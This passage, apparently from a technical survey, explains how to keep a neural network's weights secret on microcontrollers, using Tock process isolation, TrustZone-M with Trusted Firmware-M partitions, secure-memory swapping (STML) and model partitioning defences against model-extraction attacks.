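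Memory is the larger overhead. The 2017 kernel took up 87 KB of flash and 12.4 KB of SRAM, including its stack. This fits in the space reserved for the operating system on the example chip, but would use up much of a smaller chip's memory. Each process also needs its own stack and, in that version, 164 bytes of kernel records.

### What Tock trusts

Tock turns the MPU off while the kernel runs, so the MPU can't stop a faulty radio driver in the kernel from reading the weights. Tock relies on Rust to prevent such reads. In ordinary Rust code, the compiler rejects programs that could read memory through an invented address. Programmers can bypass this restriction with code marked "unsafe", but Tock forbids such code in its kernel extensions, which it calls capsules. A capsule can use only its own data and whatever other parts of the kernel explicitly give it. The compiler does most of the checking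 in advance, so the isolation adds almost no run-time overhead.

*Tiered Trust for Useful Embedded Systems Security* (Ayers, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting levels of trust. Applications are completely untrusted. The kernel relies on capsules not to hang or crash the system, but it doesn't rely on them to protect secrets they can't access. Only the core of the kernel is fully trusted, and at the time this was about 12,000 of the kernel's 45,000 lines. If the kernel were written in C, all 45,000 lines would be in the trusted computing base (TCB) for the weights.

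The TCB also includes the Rust compiler and the application loader, the program that installs new applications. The loader can read and write any application's memory, so a malicious loader could copy the weights out of the engine's process. The engine must also be trusted not to put weights in its answers.

Tock also protects availability. When an application sets a timer or starts a radio transmission, the kernel records the request in a part of that application's own memory, called a grant, and uses the MPU to block the application from accessing it. The step counter can therefore exhaust only its own memory. If all applications drew on one shared pool, a hostile one could request thousands of timers and leave no memory for the classifier. If the step counter crashes, the kernel can reclaim its whole block of memory at once.

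The alternative is to reserve memory for every possible request in advance. Levy and colleagues tested this with a modified version of TinyOS, an older operating system for sensors. Each thread needed about 710 bytes of kernel memory and could use at most 22% of it at any time.

Schuermann, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reported in *Tock* that the system was running on tens of millions of computers. Its developers designed it for networks of city sensors, but outside universities it is now mainly used on security chips, which store keys and check the start-up software of laptops and servers. Google has used it in a security key and in the security chip of its Chromebooks. One of these uses required the kernel to check a separate signature for each application, and this work later made it possible to install applications without restarting, both of which a camera with an app store would need.

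The server company Oxide dropped Tock after a few months and wrote its own operating system. Tock's system calls return before the requested work is finished, which saves energy on a sensor but complicated Oxide's simple step-by-step programs. The Chromebook team made its own version of Tock, partly because a single operation could take four system calls and the extra code used up scarce flash memory.

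This record shows that process isolation is practical on very small chips in commercial products. It is weaker evidence of how well Tock would withstand an open app store, where anyone can submit code designed to break out. Schuermann and colleagues found that Rust did little to prevent logic errors in the code that manages memory protection, and an attacker would look for such errors.

### Proving that the isolation works

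Rindisbacher, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *TickTock*, looked for these errors by trying to prove that Tock had none. They used Flux, a tool that lets programmers write down conditions as annotations in Rust code and checks, before the program runs, that the code always meets them. One set of conditions describes a process's block of memory, with the application's part at the bottom and the kernel's grant at the top:

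block start ≤ end of application's part < start of grant ≤ block end

The attempt uncovered seven bugs, six of which broke isolation. One came from the MPU's subregions. Suppose an application asks for 7,000 bytes and the MPU can only allow access in 512-byte subregions. The application gets 14 of them, or 7,168 bytes. If the kernel starts its grant right after byte 7,000, the application can read and overwrite the grant's first 168 bytes. Tock's developers had added a check for this kind of overlap, but it missed some cases.

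Another bug, worse for a model's owner, left the processor in privileged mode when some of Tock's code switched to a process. The MPU table was correct, but an application running in privileged mode could bypass it, so the weight-stealing loop would have worked again.

Rindisbacher and colleagues then wrote TickTock, a modified version of the kernel. The original code worked out the memory layout and the MPU settings together, and the kernel's record of the layout could differ from what the hardware enforced. TickTock first uses the MPU code to find which regions the hardware can provide, then places the grant after the actual end of the application's part of memory. The proof shows that a process can access only its own code, stack, data and heap (the memory it requests while running).

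The isolation proof took 3,603 lines of annotations for 22,131 lines of code, or about one line for every six. Earlier operating system proofs were often 10 to 100 times as long as the kernel, though many showed that the whole kernel worked correctly, not only that it isolated processes. Flux checks everything in about three minutes, so developers can rerun it after each change. Switching between a process and the kernel took 0.3% longer than in Tock, and some memory operations were faster.

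The proof still rests on some unproved assumptions. Flux does not check 125 of the 2,581 functions against their conditions, although the researchers proved some of the missing facts with another tool. The proof also depends on the correctness of the Rust compiler, Flux itself and the hardware description, which comes from the chip manuals. The memory proof covers Armv7-M and three RISC-V platforms, while the proof about interrupts covers only Armv7-M. Neither covers Armv8-M chips, whose simpler region rules would suit the example model better.

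### Confining applications without an MPU

A chip without a suitable MPU can confine applications in software. Developers compile the application to bytecode, instructions for an imaginary processor, and an interpreter program on the device carries them out. Levy and colleagues noted that some microcontroller systems already isolated applications this way. Options include WebAssembly, a bytecode format first designed for web browsers, and smaller virtual machines made for microcontrollers.

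In WebAssembly, an application's addresses are positions in a block of memory that the interpreter provides. If the step counter had a standard 64 KB block and tried to read from 0x0803A000, the interpreter would treat this as position 134,455,296. The block has only 65,536 positions, so the interpreter would stop the program. The bytecode has no instruction for reading the chip's real addresses.

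The interpreter runs several processor instructions for each bytecode instruction. The slowdown depends on the interpreter and the program. As a rough estimate, if each bytecode instruction takes 30 cycles and the step counter runs 25,000 of them per second, it would use 750,000 cycles per second, or 0.7% of the processor's time at 110 MHz. But if the inference engine ran 30 times slower, a one-second classification would take half a minute. It therefore makes sense to interpret the application and run the engine as machine code.

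Memory can be a bigger problem than speed. WebAssembly normally allocates memory in pages of 64 KB, which is twice what the step counter needs and a quarter of the example chip's SRAM. The interpreter also needs flash for its code and SRAM for its own data. Compiling the bytecode to machine code before installation, with the address checks left in, would avoid most of the slowdown, but the compiler would then become part of the TCB.

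A sandbox's protection also depends on which functions it exposes to applications. If scripts can reach every peripheral, as on the Frame smart glasses, a script may be able to use a flash controller or DMA unit to read the weights without reading memory directly. On a chip with an MPU, the maker can run the interpreter in an unprivileged process, so that the MPU's region table still limits which memory an attacker can access after escaping the sandbox.

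### When the attacker controls the kernel

None of this protects the weights from an attacker who controls privileged code. Such an attacker can add a region or switch off the MPU with a single write. On Tock, the attacker can also read the weights directly because the kernel already runs with the MPU off. Locked PMP entries do not help either if the kernel needs to read the weights. RISC-V International designed them for buggy machine-mode software and states that no guarantee is possible once an attacker has fully compromised that software.

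The MPU checks only the processor's own memory accesses, so an application that can program a DMA unit can bypass it. For this reason, Levy and colleagues found they could not safely give processes direct control of the Bluetooth radio on one Nordic chip. Tock allows only the kernel to access registers that can program DMA.

Keeping the weights from a hostile operating system requires a TEE, which on Cortex-M chips usually means TrustZone-M. Some RISC-V chips can do this with a third privilege level between machine mode and user mode. The operating system runs at that level, while a smaller piece of firmware in machine mode controls the PMP and can deny the operating system access to the weights. RISC-V International's *RISC-V S-level Physical Memory Protection (SPMP)* defines a separate region table that the operating system can use to confine applications.

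## TrustZone-M: two worlds on one processor

An attacker who takes over the camera's operating system can switch off the MPU that confines the step counter. TrustZone-M, an optional part of Arm's newer Armv8-M design, also protects the weights from the operating system. It divides the chip into a Secure and a Non-secure world, which take turns on the same processor. Non-secure code, including the operating system, can use only Non-secure memory, while Secure code can use both.

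### How an address becomes Secure

TrustZone-M separates the two worlds by memory address. The processor is in Secure state when it runs code from Secure memory and in Non-secure state when it runs code from Non-secure memory. Two units classify each address (Arm, 2025). The chip's designer builds in the Implementation Defined Attribution Unit (IDAU), usually with a fixed map. Privileged Secure software programs the Security Attribution Unit (SAU), which often has four or eight regions. If the two units disagree, the stricter classification applies, so software can make an address Secure when the IDAU marks it Non-secure, but not the reverse.

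A third type of memory, Non-secure callable, holds the entry points to the Secure world. Non-secure code cannot read or write it, but can jump to an instruction there called SG, for secure gateway. SG works as an entry point only in this memory, because otherwise any Secure data containing its encoding, 0xE97FE97F, could become one. A model file might contain those four bytes by chance, or because its supplier put them there.

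Arm's *TrustZone Technology Microcontroller System Hardware Design Concepts User Guide* (2023) recommends giving each memory location two addresses, one Secure and one Non-secure, only one of which works at a time. In its example, the Secure address is 0x10000000 higher. The table applies this scheme to the camera and uses some of the camera's free flash for the Secure firmware.

| Contents | Type | Working address |
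|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Non-secure | 0x08000000 |
| Inference engine | Secure | 0x18020000 |
| Weights | Secure | 0x1803A000 |
| Step counter's code | Non-secure | 0x08050000 |
| Secure firmware | Secure | 0x18060000 |
| Entry points | Non-secure callable | 0x1807F000 |
| Activation memory | Secure | 0x30008000 |
| Step counter's data | Non-secure | 0x20021000 |

The processor labels each memory request as Secure or Non-secure before sending it over the bus, the wiring that connects it to the memories and peripherals. A gate in front of each memory checks the label against its record of which blocks are Secure. Arm suggests 512-byte blocks for a chip with 256 KB of SRAM. After a reset, every block is Secure until the start-up code releases some to the Non-secure world. Saß and colleagues aimed their voltage glitches at this set-up phase.

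The step counter's weight-stealing loop can now fail in two ways. If it reads from 0x1803A000, the processor raises a fault because Non-secure code is using a Secure address. If it reads from the old address, 0x0803A000, the processor labels the request Non-secure, and the flash gate rejects it because the block is Secure. The loop then gets zeros or a bus error, depending on the chip's settings.

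Arm advises treating the first kind of fault as a possible attack and not running any more Non-secure code, for instance by restarting the device. A stray pointer in a step counter could therefore restart the whole camera, whereas an operating system that uses only an MPU could stop only that application.

### One call to the classifier

Suppose the step counter again wants to classify an image of 3,072 bytes. The maker could offer it this Secure function:

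```c
int __attribute__((cmse_nonsecure_entry))
classify(const uint8_t *image)
{
    static uint8_t copy[3072];
    image = cmse_check_address_range((void *)image, sizeof copy,
                                     CMSE_NONSECURE | CMSE_MPU_READ);
    if (image == NULL)
        return -1;
    memcpy(copy, image, sizeof copy);
    return run_model(copy);
}
```

The attribute in the first line makes the compiler and linker generate the entry point and the code for a safe return. The call then goes as follows:

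1. The step counter calls `classify` like any other function, without going through the operating system. The call leads to the entry point in Non-secure callable memory.
2. The SG instruction at the entry point switches the processor to Secure state. It also sets the lowest bit of the return address to 0, which records that the caller was Non-secure. The next instruction jumps to the function itself.
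3. The function checks that the step counter may read the whole buffer. An instruction called TT reports an address's security state, permissions and region number. If the first and last bytes are in the same regions, all the bytes between them have the same permissions.
4. The function copies the image into Secure memory and runs the engine, which reads the weights at their Secure address.
5. The answer goes into a register. The compiler's code clears the other registers that could hold secrets, since both worlds share them.
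6. An instruction called BXNS reads the lowest bit of the return address and returns to the step counter in Non-secure state.

The check in the third step also applies the permissions that the Non-secure operating system has set in its own MPU, so the step counter can't use the classifier to read the operating system's data either.

The SoftFP compiler option can leave 16 floating-point registers uncleared on return, and an engine that calculates with floating-point weights could leave some of those weights in them. Arm recommends against using this option with TrustZone-M.

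### When a pointer check is missing

If `classify` did not check the address, the step counter could pass 0x1803A000 as its image. The hardware would allow the read because Secure code would be making it. The engine would then classify 3,072 bytes of its own weights and return a label, which would reveal little. The risk would be greater if the maker also offered a function that brightens an image and writes the result to a buffer chosen by the caller. The step counter could run that function on the weights 3,072 bytes at a time, undo the brightening, and recover the whole model in 26 calls, except for any values that were clipped.

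An unchecked output address is just as dangerous. The step counter could make the function overwrite Secure memory, for example to change the classifier's results or a return address on the Secure stack. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack because it tricks trusted code into using its permissions on an attacker's behalf.

An attacker may be able to change an address after a Secure function has checked it. Suppose the step counter passes a small record containing the image's address, and the function checks that address in place. A Non-secure interrupt handler could replace the address with 0x1803A000 before the function reads it again. The function should therefore copy the record into Secure memory first, then check and use only the copy.

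Even specialists make these mistakes. Trusted Firmware-M, the standard software for the Secure world, had two such flaws in the code that passes messages between processors on chips that run Non-secure software on a separate core. Trusted Firmware-M's *Advisory TFMV-8* (2024) explains that a failed request could make the Secure code write data back using a length it had never checked. According to *CVE-2024-45746 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, an attacker could write anywhere in the Secure firmware and take control of it.

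The developers fixed that flaw in version 2.1.1, but a similar one remained in every release up to 2.3.0. Trusted Firmware-M's *Advisory TFMV-10* (2026) describes how code for two chips, the PSoC 64 and the RP2350, stored addresses supplied by Non-secure software without checking them. The Secure code later read from and wrote to those addresses. Neither flaw affects the camera's direct calls on a single processor, but a maker who adds its own functions has to write the same kinds of checks.

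### What a compromised operating system can do

If the Secure code makes no such mistake, an attacker who controls the entire Non-secure operating system still cannot read the weights. Each world can have its own MPU, and the attacker controls only the Non-secure one. Only privileged Secure software can change the SAU, and the gates accept settings only from the Secure world.

The attacker can do almost everything else. The operating system passes images to the classifier and receives its answers, so the attacker can spy on the images and falsify the answers. The attacker can also stop calling the classifier, or call it as often as the Secure code allows and use the answers to build a copy of the model. To protect the images as well, the maker would have to give the camera interface to the Secure world, which would add the camera driver to the trusted code.

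Peripherals that access memory directly need the same care. Arm warns against letting Non-secure software program a DMA unit that can make Secure requests, because the software could use it to copy the weights into Non-secure memory.

### Trusted Firmware-M and its partitions

A maker could write all the Secure software itself, but most would start from Trusted Firmware-M, an open-source package that provides cryptography, protected storage, attestation and firmware updates. The project has promised to maintain version 2.3.0 until March 2029 (Kuriakose, 2026).

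The package follows Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA), a set of specifications for securing small devices. It groups services into secure partitions, and a program called the Secure Partition Manager passes requests to them. The most trusted partitions hold the platform's own services, such as cryptography, and make up the PSA Root of Trust. The Application Root of Trust contains less critical services and would also contain a partition that a maker adds to run a neural network.

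By default, the partitions can't tell which Non-secure application sent a request. The developer guide *Trusted Firmware-M Technical Overview* (2023) describes an optional extension that attaches an identity to each request.

The Non-secure operating system supplies these identities, so an attacker who controls it can impersonate any application. A limit on queries per application works only while the operating system is uncompromised, so the model's owner would also need a limit for the whole device.

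### Keeping the model supplier from the platform's keys

If an outside company supplies the inference engine, moving it into the Secure world could give that company access to the device's keys. Arm's *FF-M Isolation* defines three isolation levels, each adding boundaries to the one before. The table assumes that the engine runs in its own application partition and that the keys are in the working memory of the platform's services.

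| Level | Added boundary | Can the engine read the keys? | Can another supplier's partition read the activation memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Between the Secure and Non-secure worlds | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Between platform services and application partitions | No | Yes |
| 3 | Between individual application partitions | No | No |

At levels 2 and 3, application partitions run unprivileged, and the manager confines them with the Secure MPU much as Tock confines its processes. At level 1, a supplier's code can read anything in the Secure world, even if the maker calls it a partition.

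The weights may be less protected than they appear in the table. The mandatory rules cover only data that changes while the program runs. Hiding a partition's code and constants is optional, and the standard Trusted Firmware-M set-up puts the constants of all partitions in one region that every partition can read. Weights compiled into the firmware are constants, so another supplier's partition could read them even at level 3.

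A maker can change this set-up so that the weights are readable only while the engine's partition is running. By Arm's count, hiding code and constants raises the MPU regions needed from five to nine, plus one for each peripheral that the partition uses. Nine is too many for an MPU with eight regions, although a default rule for privileged code can save some. Giving each partition its own copy of the shared library code reduces the number to six. Alternatively, the engine could decrypt the weights into 76.375 KB of its own SRAM, where the mandatory rules protect them.

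None of the levels protects the weights from the partition manager, which controls the Secure MPU. The model's owner has to trust the maker's privileged code, and bugs in that code can break the boundaries between partitions. Trusted Firmware-M's *Advisory TFMV-7* (2023) describes such a bug in a debugging option. A partition could use a request to print a message to make the privileged code print the contents of any memory address, including those the partition could not read itself.

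On chips with the original Armv8-M design, a hostile supplier could also cooperate with an attacker who controls the operating system. Interrupt handlers always run privileged, and a call between the worlds doesn't change that. If a Non-secure handler could call the supplier's code directly, that code would run as privileged Secure code and could read the keys. The newer Armv8.1-M design lets software mark a partition's code so that it never runs privileged. Trusted Firmware-M uses this marking where available and also sends Non-secure calls through a few entry points of its own, making the attack harder on older chips.

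### Should the whole engine run in the Secure world?

The main objection is that a large and frequently changing library would become part of the most privileged code on the device. The example engine takes up 104 KB of flash, compared with 68 KB for the medium version of Trusted Firmware-M, so adding it would more than double the Secure code. New models may need new operations, which would mean updating Secure code more often. The engine also processes input from untrusted applications, so at level 1, a malformed request that triggers a bug in the engine could give the step counter's author the weights, the device keys and control over updates.

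Partitions address much of this objection. At level 2, the same bug would still expose the weights, because the engine has to read them, but it would not expose the platform's keys. This mostly benefits the maker and the user. An owner whose model runs in the only application partition gains little from a higher level, except that the code guarding the weights is protected from bugs in the owner's engine.

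The cost in memory is moderate. Trusted Firmware-M's *Version 2.3.0* lists these sizes for a reference platform, without an inference engine:

| Configuration | Isolation level | Flash | SRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 50.8 KB | 13.0 KB |
| Medium, no application partitions | 1 | 60.3 KB | 27.9 KB |
| Medium | 2 | 68.0 KB | 40.2 KB |
| Large | 3 | 110.5 KB | 46.5 KB |

Moving from level 1 to level 2 in the medium configuration adds 7.8 KB of flash and 12.3 KB of SRAM. Some of this is for an extra storage service, and some of the SRAM is probably for the separate stacks that isolated partitions need. The large configuration is much bigger mainly because it includes more cryptography. Its partition manager is only 202 bytes larger than the medium one's, so a maker could probably have level 3 without the other features for little more memory than level 2 uses.

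All of these configurations fit on the example chip, but the medium one would leave about 72 KB of flash free, slightly too little to store a second copy of the model during an update. Larger models run short of Secure memory much sooner.

Isolation also takes time, because the manager has to switch stacks and MPU regions between partitions. Even if this added 20,000 cycles to a request, the delay would be 0.18 milliseconds at 110 MHz, while the classification takes more than a second.

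Arm describes a lighter arrangement for suppliers who distrust one another. A small library manager uses the Secure MPU to block all libraries but one. When Non-secure code calls a blocked library, the MPU raises a fault, and the manager swaps the MPU regions and the stack before resuming the call. Repeated calls to the same library add almost no overhead. But because Non-secure code calls these libraries directly, the arrangement is more exposed on the original Armv8-M design to a supplier who cooperates with a compromised operating system.

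If the maker trains its own model and maintains its own engine, level 1 may be acceptable on a chip with very little memory. If an outside supplier provides the engine, the maker needs at least level 2 to protect its keys. Two competing suppliers would need level 3 with hidden constants. VECODI avoids the choice by running inference outside the Secure world.

### Interrupts and deadlines

A classification that takes more than a second could make the rest of the camera miss its deadlines. A Bluetooth radio, for example, may need servicing every few tens of milliseconds. TrustZone-M allows a Non-secure interrupt to pause Secure code. The processor saves the Secure registers on the Secure stack and clears them before it starts the Non-secure handler, so the handler can't read weights or intermediate results from them. Saving the extra registers makes the interrupt slightly slower.

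The maker can also hold off Non-secure interrupts. *Non-Secure Interrupt Handling* describes an early design of Trusted Firmware-M that did this throughout a Secure service. This is simpler to secure and suits a short cryptographic operation, but during a classification it would delay the radio by over a second. Later versions hold off interrupts only during short critical sections. *TF-M*, the 2023 announcement of version 2.0.0, reported shorter delays at levels 2 and 3 after developers optimised these sections.

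If interrupts are allowed, the operating system may switch to another application while the engine is paused. That application could call the classifier again and overwrite the first call's activation memory. Armv8.1-M has a setting that raises a fault on such a second call, and version 2.3.0 of Trusted Firmware-M added its own checks. Interrupts also let an attacker time the Secure code.

Trusted Firmware-M handles only one Secure request from the Non-secure world at a time. The standard interface makes other applications wait, on the assumption that simultaneous requests are rare. This is reasonable for short operations, but an application that needs to encrypt a Bluetooth message might have to wait for a whole classification to finish. The maker could avoid this by having the engine return after each layer and keep its intermediate results in Secure memory until the next call. The encryption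 request would then wait for one layer at most, but the engine would have to check that the next call belonged to the same classification.

The Secure world may have deadlines too, for instance when the model monitors a heartbeat. Normally, both worlds share one range of interrupt priorities, so a hostile operating system could flood the processor with high-priority Non-secure interrupts. A setting called PRIS moves all Non-secure interrupts into the lower half of the range, which lets a Secure timer in the upper half interrupt any of them. But this guarantees time only for the timer's short handler. Non-secure interrupts can still preempt a classification that runs as ordinary Secure code, and running it inside the handler would block them all again.

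## Fitting a model into secure memory

The camera's applications cannot use memory reserved for the Secure world, even while the classifier is idle. The medium, level 2 version of Trusted Firmware-M uses about 40 KB of SRAM, and the engine needs another 100 KB for activations. Together they use 55% of the example chip's 256 KB. The operating system and the step counter use 32 KB each, which leaves about 52 KB, enough for only one more 32 KB application.

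On a chip without this division, the operating system could let other software use the activation memory between classifications. Trusted Firmware-M normally fixes the boundary at start-up, so the memory can't be shared this way. Flash is less of a problem, because the weights take up the same space in either world.

In *SecureQNN*, Costa, Gomes and colleagues (2023) measured memory use on a board from the STM32L5 family, whose memory sizes match the example chip's. They ran two quantised networks, which store their weights as small integers, entirely in the Secure world. The first, which sorts 32 × 32 images into ten classes, used 55.51% of the board's SRAM and 22.49% of its flash. The second, which detects people in 96 × 96 images, used 69.43% of the SRAM and 55.51% of the flash.

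Costa and colleagues concluded that running a whole network in the Secure world is not feasible in a real product. That conclusion seems too strong for a camera with one or two small applications, but a device with a larger model or many applications would run out of memory. The designer of such a device could move memory between the worlds as each needs it, or keep only part of the model in the Secure world.

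### Moving memory between the worlds

In *IP Protection in TinyML* (2023), Wang, Wu and colleagues presented STML, an early system for keeping a whole model secret on a microcontroller with TrustZone-M. They assumed an attacker who controls all the Non-secure software and can read any storage shared by the Secure and Non-secure worlds, such as an SD card. They trusted the chip and the Secure software, and did not consider denial of service, side channels, physical attacks or attacks on the encryption itself.

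STML runs the network in the Secure world one layer at a time, which reduces the SRAM it needs at any moment. Layers that don't fit in the internal flash are stored encrypted on the SD card. When the engine reaches one of these layers, the Secure software copies its weights into Secure SRAM and decrypts them there.

Sometimes even a single layer is too big. Yang, Ramshankar and colleagues, in *Securing Deep Neural Networks on Edge from Membership Inference Attacks*, dealt with this on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a small computer with a phone-class processor. Its Secure operating system allowed at most 16 MB of working memory, while one of their networks could need over 900 MB. A convolutional layer adds up contributions from separate input channels, so the Secure software can load the weights for a few channels, add their contribution to a running total, and reuse the memory for the next few. Yang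 and colleagues wanted to hide which data had trained the model, but the same splitting would also work when the goal is to prevent the model's theft.

STML also moves SRAM from one world to the other. Suppose an urgent Non-secure task interrupts the classifier while it is using 150 KB of Secure SRAM, and the Secure world can keep only 100 KB. A safe switch would go like this:

1. The Secure software encrypts the other 50 KB and writes it to the SD card.
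2. It wipes those 50 KB of SRAM and marks them as Non-secure.
3. The task runs, with 156 KB of SRAM available to the Non-secure world.
4. When the task has finished, the Secure software takes the memory back, reads the 50 KB from the card, decrypts it, and resumes the classification.

If the Secure world is using *N* KB and keeps *C* KB, it has to move out max(*N* − *C*, 0) KB. The Non-secure world may have to move data too. If its tasks still occupy 130 KB when the classifier needs its 150 KB back, the two worlds together need 280 KB, which is 24 KB more than the chip has. STML puts those 24 KB on the card without encrypting them, since the attacker could read them anyway.

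Wang and colleagues aimed only to keep the model secret. A maker who also needs correct answers would have to authenticate the data on the card and guard against rollback.

### Choosing what to move

Reading a layer from the SD card takes time, so STML keeps as much of the model as possible in internal flash. If the chip has *I* KB of flash, the Non-secure software needs *I*ₙ and the Secure code needs *I*꜀, the layers kept inside must satisfy:

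total size of the chosen layers ≤ *I* − *I*ₙ − *I*꜀

Choosing the layers that best fill this space is a version of the knapsack problem. Suppose 100 KB is free and the layers take up 60, 50, 45 and 10 KB. If the developer starts with the largest layer, only the 10 KB one still fits, for a total of 70 KB. The 50 and 45 KB layers together fill 95 KB, so less of the model has to come from the card. STML finds the best combination with dynamic programming, which builds the answer from the solutions to smaller versions of the problem.

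Dividing the SRAM is harder because the best division can change at every switch between the worlds. STML looks for the list of Secure memory sizes, one for each switch, that gives the shortest total time:

*D* = *W* + *F* + *E* + *P*

*W* is the time spent switching worlds and moving data, *F* is the time spent on inference, and *E* is the time spent encrypting and decrypting the moved data. *P* is the time spent on work that the division doesn't affect, such as loading layers from the card. A smaller Secure share pushes more of the classifier's data out and raises *W* and *E*, while a larger one pushes out the applications' data instead. Before the device ships, a program on a PC tries many lists, keeps the fastest, and combines and varies them to make new lists.

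This search depends on knowing in advance how often other tasks will interrupt the classifier and how much memory they will use. Wang and colleagues designed STML for devices with predictable workloads and suggested adapting its timing model for others. On a camera with an app store, each new application could make the chosen division poor, and a hostile application could demand memory just to keep the device busy swapping.

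Frequent swapping would also wear out the card. If a task interrupted a continuously running classifier ten times a second and displaced 50 KB each time, the camera would write more than 40 GB a day. Those writes also use battery power, but Wang and colleagues left energy use for later work.

STML can also shrink the model. It replaces some standard convolutions with a kind that first filters each channel separately and then mixes the channels. With 3 × 3 filters and 64 channels in and out, this reduces the multiplications for each image position from 36,864 to 4,672. STML also tries fewer channels and lower image resolutions, retrains each version, and rejects those that fall below the developer's minimum accuracy.

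### What the protection cost

Wang and colleagues tested STML on an STM32L562, a chip from the same STM32L5 family, with an added SD card. Their seven networks recognised spoken keywords, anomalies, people or types of object, and needed 145–420 KB of flash and 11–120 KB of SRAM. One to three Non-secure tasks ran at the same time with higher priority, switching a light on and off, keeping a log, and sampling audio.

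When the whole model fitted in Secure memory, protection added 0.0026% to the running time on average. When the model didn't fit and each world had a fixed half of the memory, the average overhead was 15%, mostly from swapping and encryption.

Optimisation then reduced the overhead by 40% on average compared with the fixed division. This figure combines reductions of 42% for inference itself, 35% for swapping and 22% for cryptography. A smaller model would also run faster on an unprotected chip, so part of the gain is unrelated to security. The 40% therefore can't be applied directly to the 15%.

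Wang and colleagues also switched off one optimisation at a time while three other tasks were running. Shrinking the models reduced inference time by 30% on average. Inference took 9.4% longer without the best choice of layers for internal flash. The biggest gain came from loading the next layer by DMA while the processor computed the current one; without this, inference took 1.5 times as long. The last two optimisations made no difference to models small enough to fit in internal flash.

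For a model like the example classifier, running everything in the Secure world adds negligible time, and the main drawback is the SRAM it uses. A model too large for the chip can still be kept entirely secret if its owner accepts slower answers and the device has external storage.

### Hiding only the last layers

The other approach, model partitioning, runs some layers in the Secure world and the rest outside it. Researchers often study model theft. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 papers, found that half of the proposed defences addressed attacks on intellectual property, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers. But most work on partitioning used phones, desktops or servers.

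SecureQNN was an early attempt to bring partitioning to Cortex-M chips. It hides the last layers, because earlier research had found that they reveal more about the classification task, while the first layers reveal more about the input. The last layers also tend to be smaller. Since the hidden layers form one block, each classification needs only one switch into the Secure world and one back.

To decide how many layers to hide, Costa and colleagues proposed playing the attacker:

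1. Hide the last layer and assume that the attacker knows the weights of all the others, as well as the network's structure and training settings.
2. Freeze the known layers and train a replacement for the hidden one. The attacker doesn't have the original training data, so the test uses altered and artificially generated versions of other images.
3. Count the epochs, or passes through this data, until the rebuilt network is as accurate as the original.
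4. If the attacker needed fewer epochs than the owner needed to train the network from scratch, hide one more layer and repeat.

Suppose the owner trained for 100 epochs. If an attacker can replace the last layer in 5 epochs, the last two in 30 and the last three in 110, SecureQNN would hide three layers.

The hidden weights stay in protected flash, and the Secure software loads them one layer at a time. Costa and colleagues estimated that the hidden part would need enough SRAM for its largest layer's weights and a convolution buffer. In 2023 they were still building the tool that chooses which layers to hide. They measured memory use with the whole network in the Secure world, where up to 69% of the SRAM was in use. Partitioning would have to improve on that baseline. They expected it to have the same latency as the baseline, because both need two switches between worlds.

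Partitioning the model on a microcontroller would duplicate part of the 104 KB engine, since both worlds need code to compute their own layers. Partitioning mainly saves SRAM, because other software can use activation memory in the Non-secure world when the classifier isn't using it.

The number of epochs is also a doubtful measure of protection. Training one small layer for an epoch takes much less computation than training the whole network, so 100 epochs may take the attacker far less computation than they took the owner. The count also leaves out data collection, which may have been the owner's largest expense. An attacker may also settle for a copy slightly less accurate than the original.

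The attacker may not need to train anything. The Non-secure world supplies the input to the hidden layers and receives their output, so an attacker there can record as many input-output pairs as the Secure code allows. If only one linear layer is hidden, the attacker can then recover its weights with basic algebra.

### Attackers who start from a public model

Developers usually build an image classifier by downloading a public model that already recognises common shapes and objects, then fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own data. An attacker can download the same public model. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) first tested partitioning against such an attacker, and *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to 20 combinations of five image networks and four datasets.

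The attacker starts with a public model of the same or an equivalent structure, replaces its layers with whatever layers the partitioned model exposes, and trains the combined network on the protected model's outputs for a set of query images. Li and colleagues kept the number of queries below 1% of the number of training images, and the protected model returned only a label for each query.

They repeated this against five kinds of partitioning and compared each stolen copy with one made when the TEE held the entire model. The table gives the average over all 20 combinations and the results for the ResNet18 network on a ten-class image dataset. Lower figures mean better protection.

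| What the TEE held | Accuracy of the copy, relative to full protection | Accuracy of the copy, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.57× | 95.91% |
| Last layer | 4.27× | 87.55% |
| First four layers | 4.10× | 93.94% |
| Largest 1% of weights | 3.85× | 89.92% |
| A random 20% of layers | 4.20× | 92.61% |
| Non-linear steps, with the other layers disguised | 4.56× | 91.58% |
| Entire model | 1.00× | 19.88% |

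Hiding the last layer of ResNet18 lowered the stolen copy's accuracy by about eight percentage points, while hiding the whole model left a copy that was right only a fifth of the time. DarkneTZ, the design that hid the last layer, was meant to stop attackers from finding out which data the model was trained on, not to prevent theft. But SecureQNN hides layers at the same end of the network to prevent theft.

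The disguised layers came from *ShadowNet* (2020), a masking scheme tested on a phone-class board. The attackers recovered 95% of the disguised weights. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) and *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) both describe successful attacks on newer masking schemes for language models.

Hiding more layers helps, but designers would have to hide most of the network. Li and colleagues calculated how much of the arithmetic had to take place inside the TEE before the copy was no better than under full protection. The average was 83% when they hid layers from the end of the network and 94% when they hid them from the start. The share also varied unpredictably. When they hid AlexNet's layers from the end, the share was 100% on two datasets but only 39% on the other two. An owner would therefore need to repeat the tests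 for each new model.

These percentages don't translate directly into memory on a microcontroller, because early convolutional layers often do a lot of arithmetic with few weights, while a final layer can have many weights and do little arithmetic. The large ratios also depend partly on the limit on queries. Someone who keeps the camera for a month could make far more queries, which would improve the copy even under full protection.

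Li and colleagues fine-tuned all their victim networks from public models, which helps an attacker who starts from the same model. They did not test small quantised networks trained from scratch on unusual sensor data, for which there may be no similar public model. But a wearable's image classifier could easily be fine-tuned from a public model, so its owner should assume that the exposed layers are nearly as useful to a thief as the whole network.

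### Separating the secrets before training

Li and colleagues attributed the problem to the order of the steps. The owner first trains the whole network on private data, which changes weights throughout the network, and only then decides which layers to hide. By then, every part of the network contains private information.

TEESlice separates the private weights from the public ones before training rather than after. The owner takes a public model, adds small layers called slices that connect its layers, and trains only the slices on the private data, leaving the public weights unchanged. Each slice is 18 times smaller than the public layer whose output it feeds into. During training, the owner repeatedly removes the least important slices and retrains the rest, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original network's. The public layers can then run outside the TEE, because anyone can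 already download their weights.

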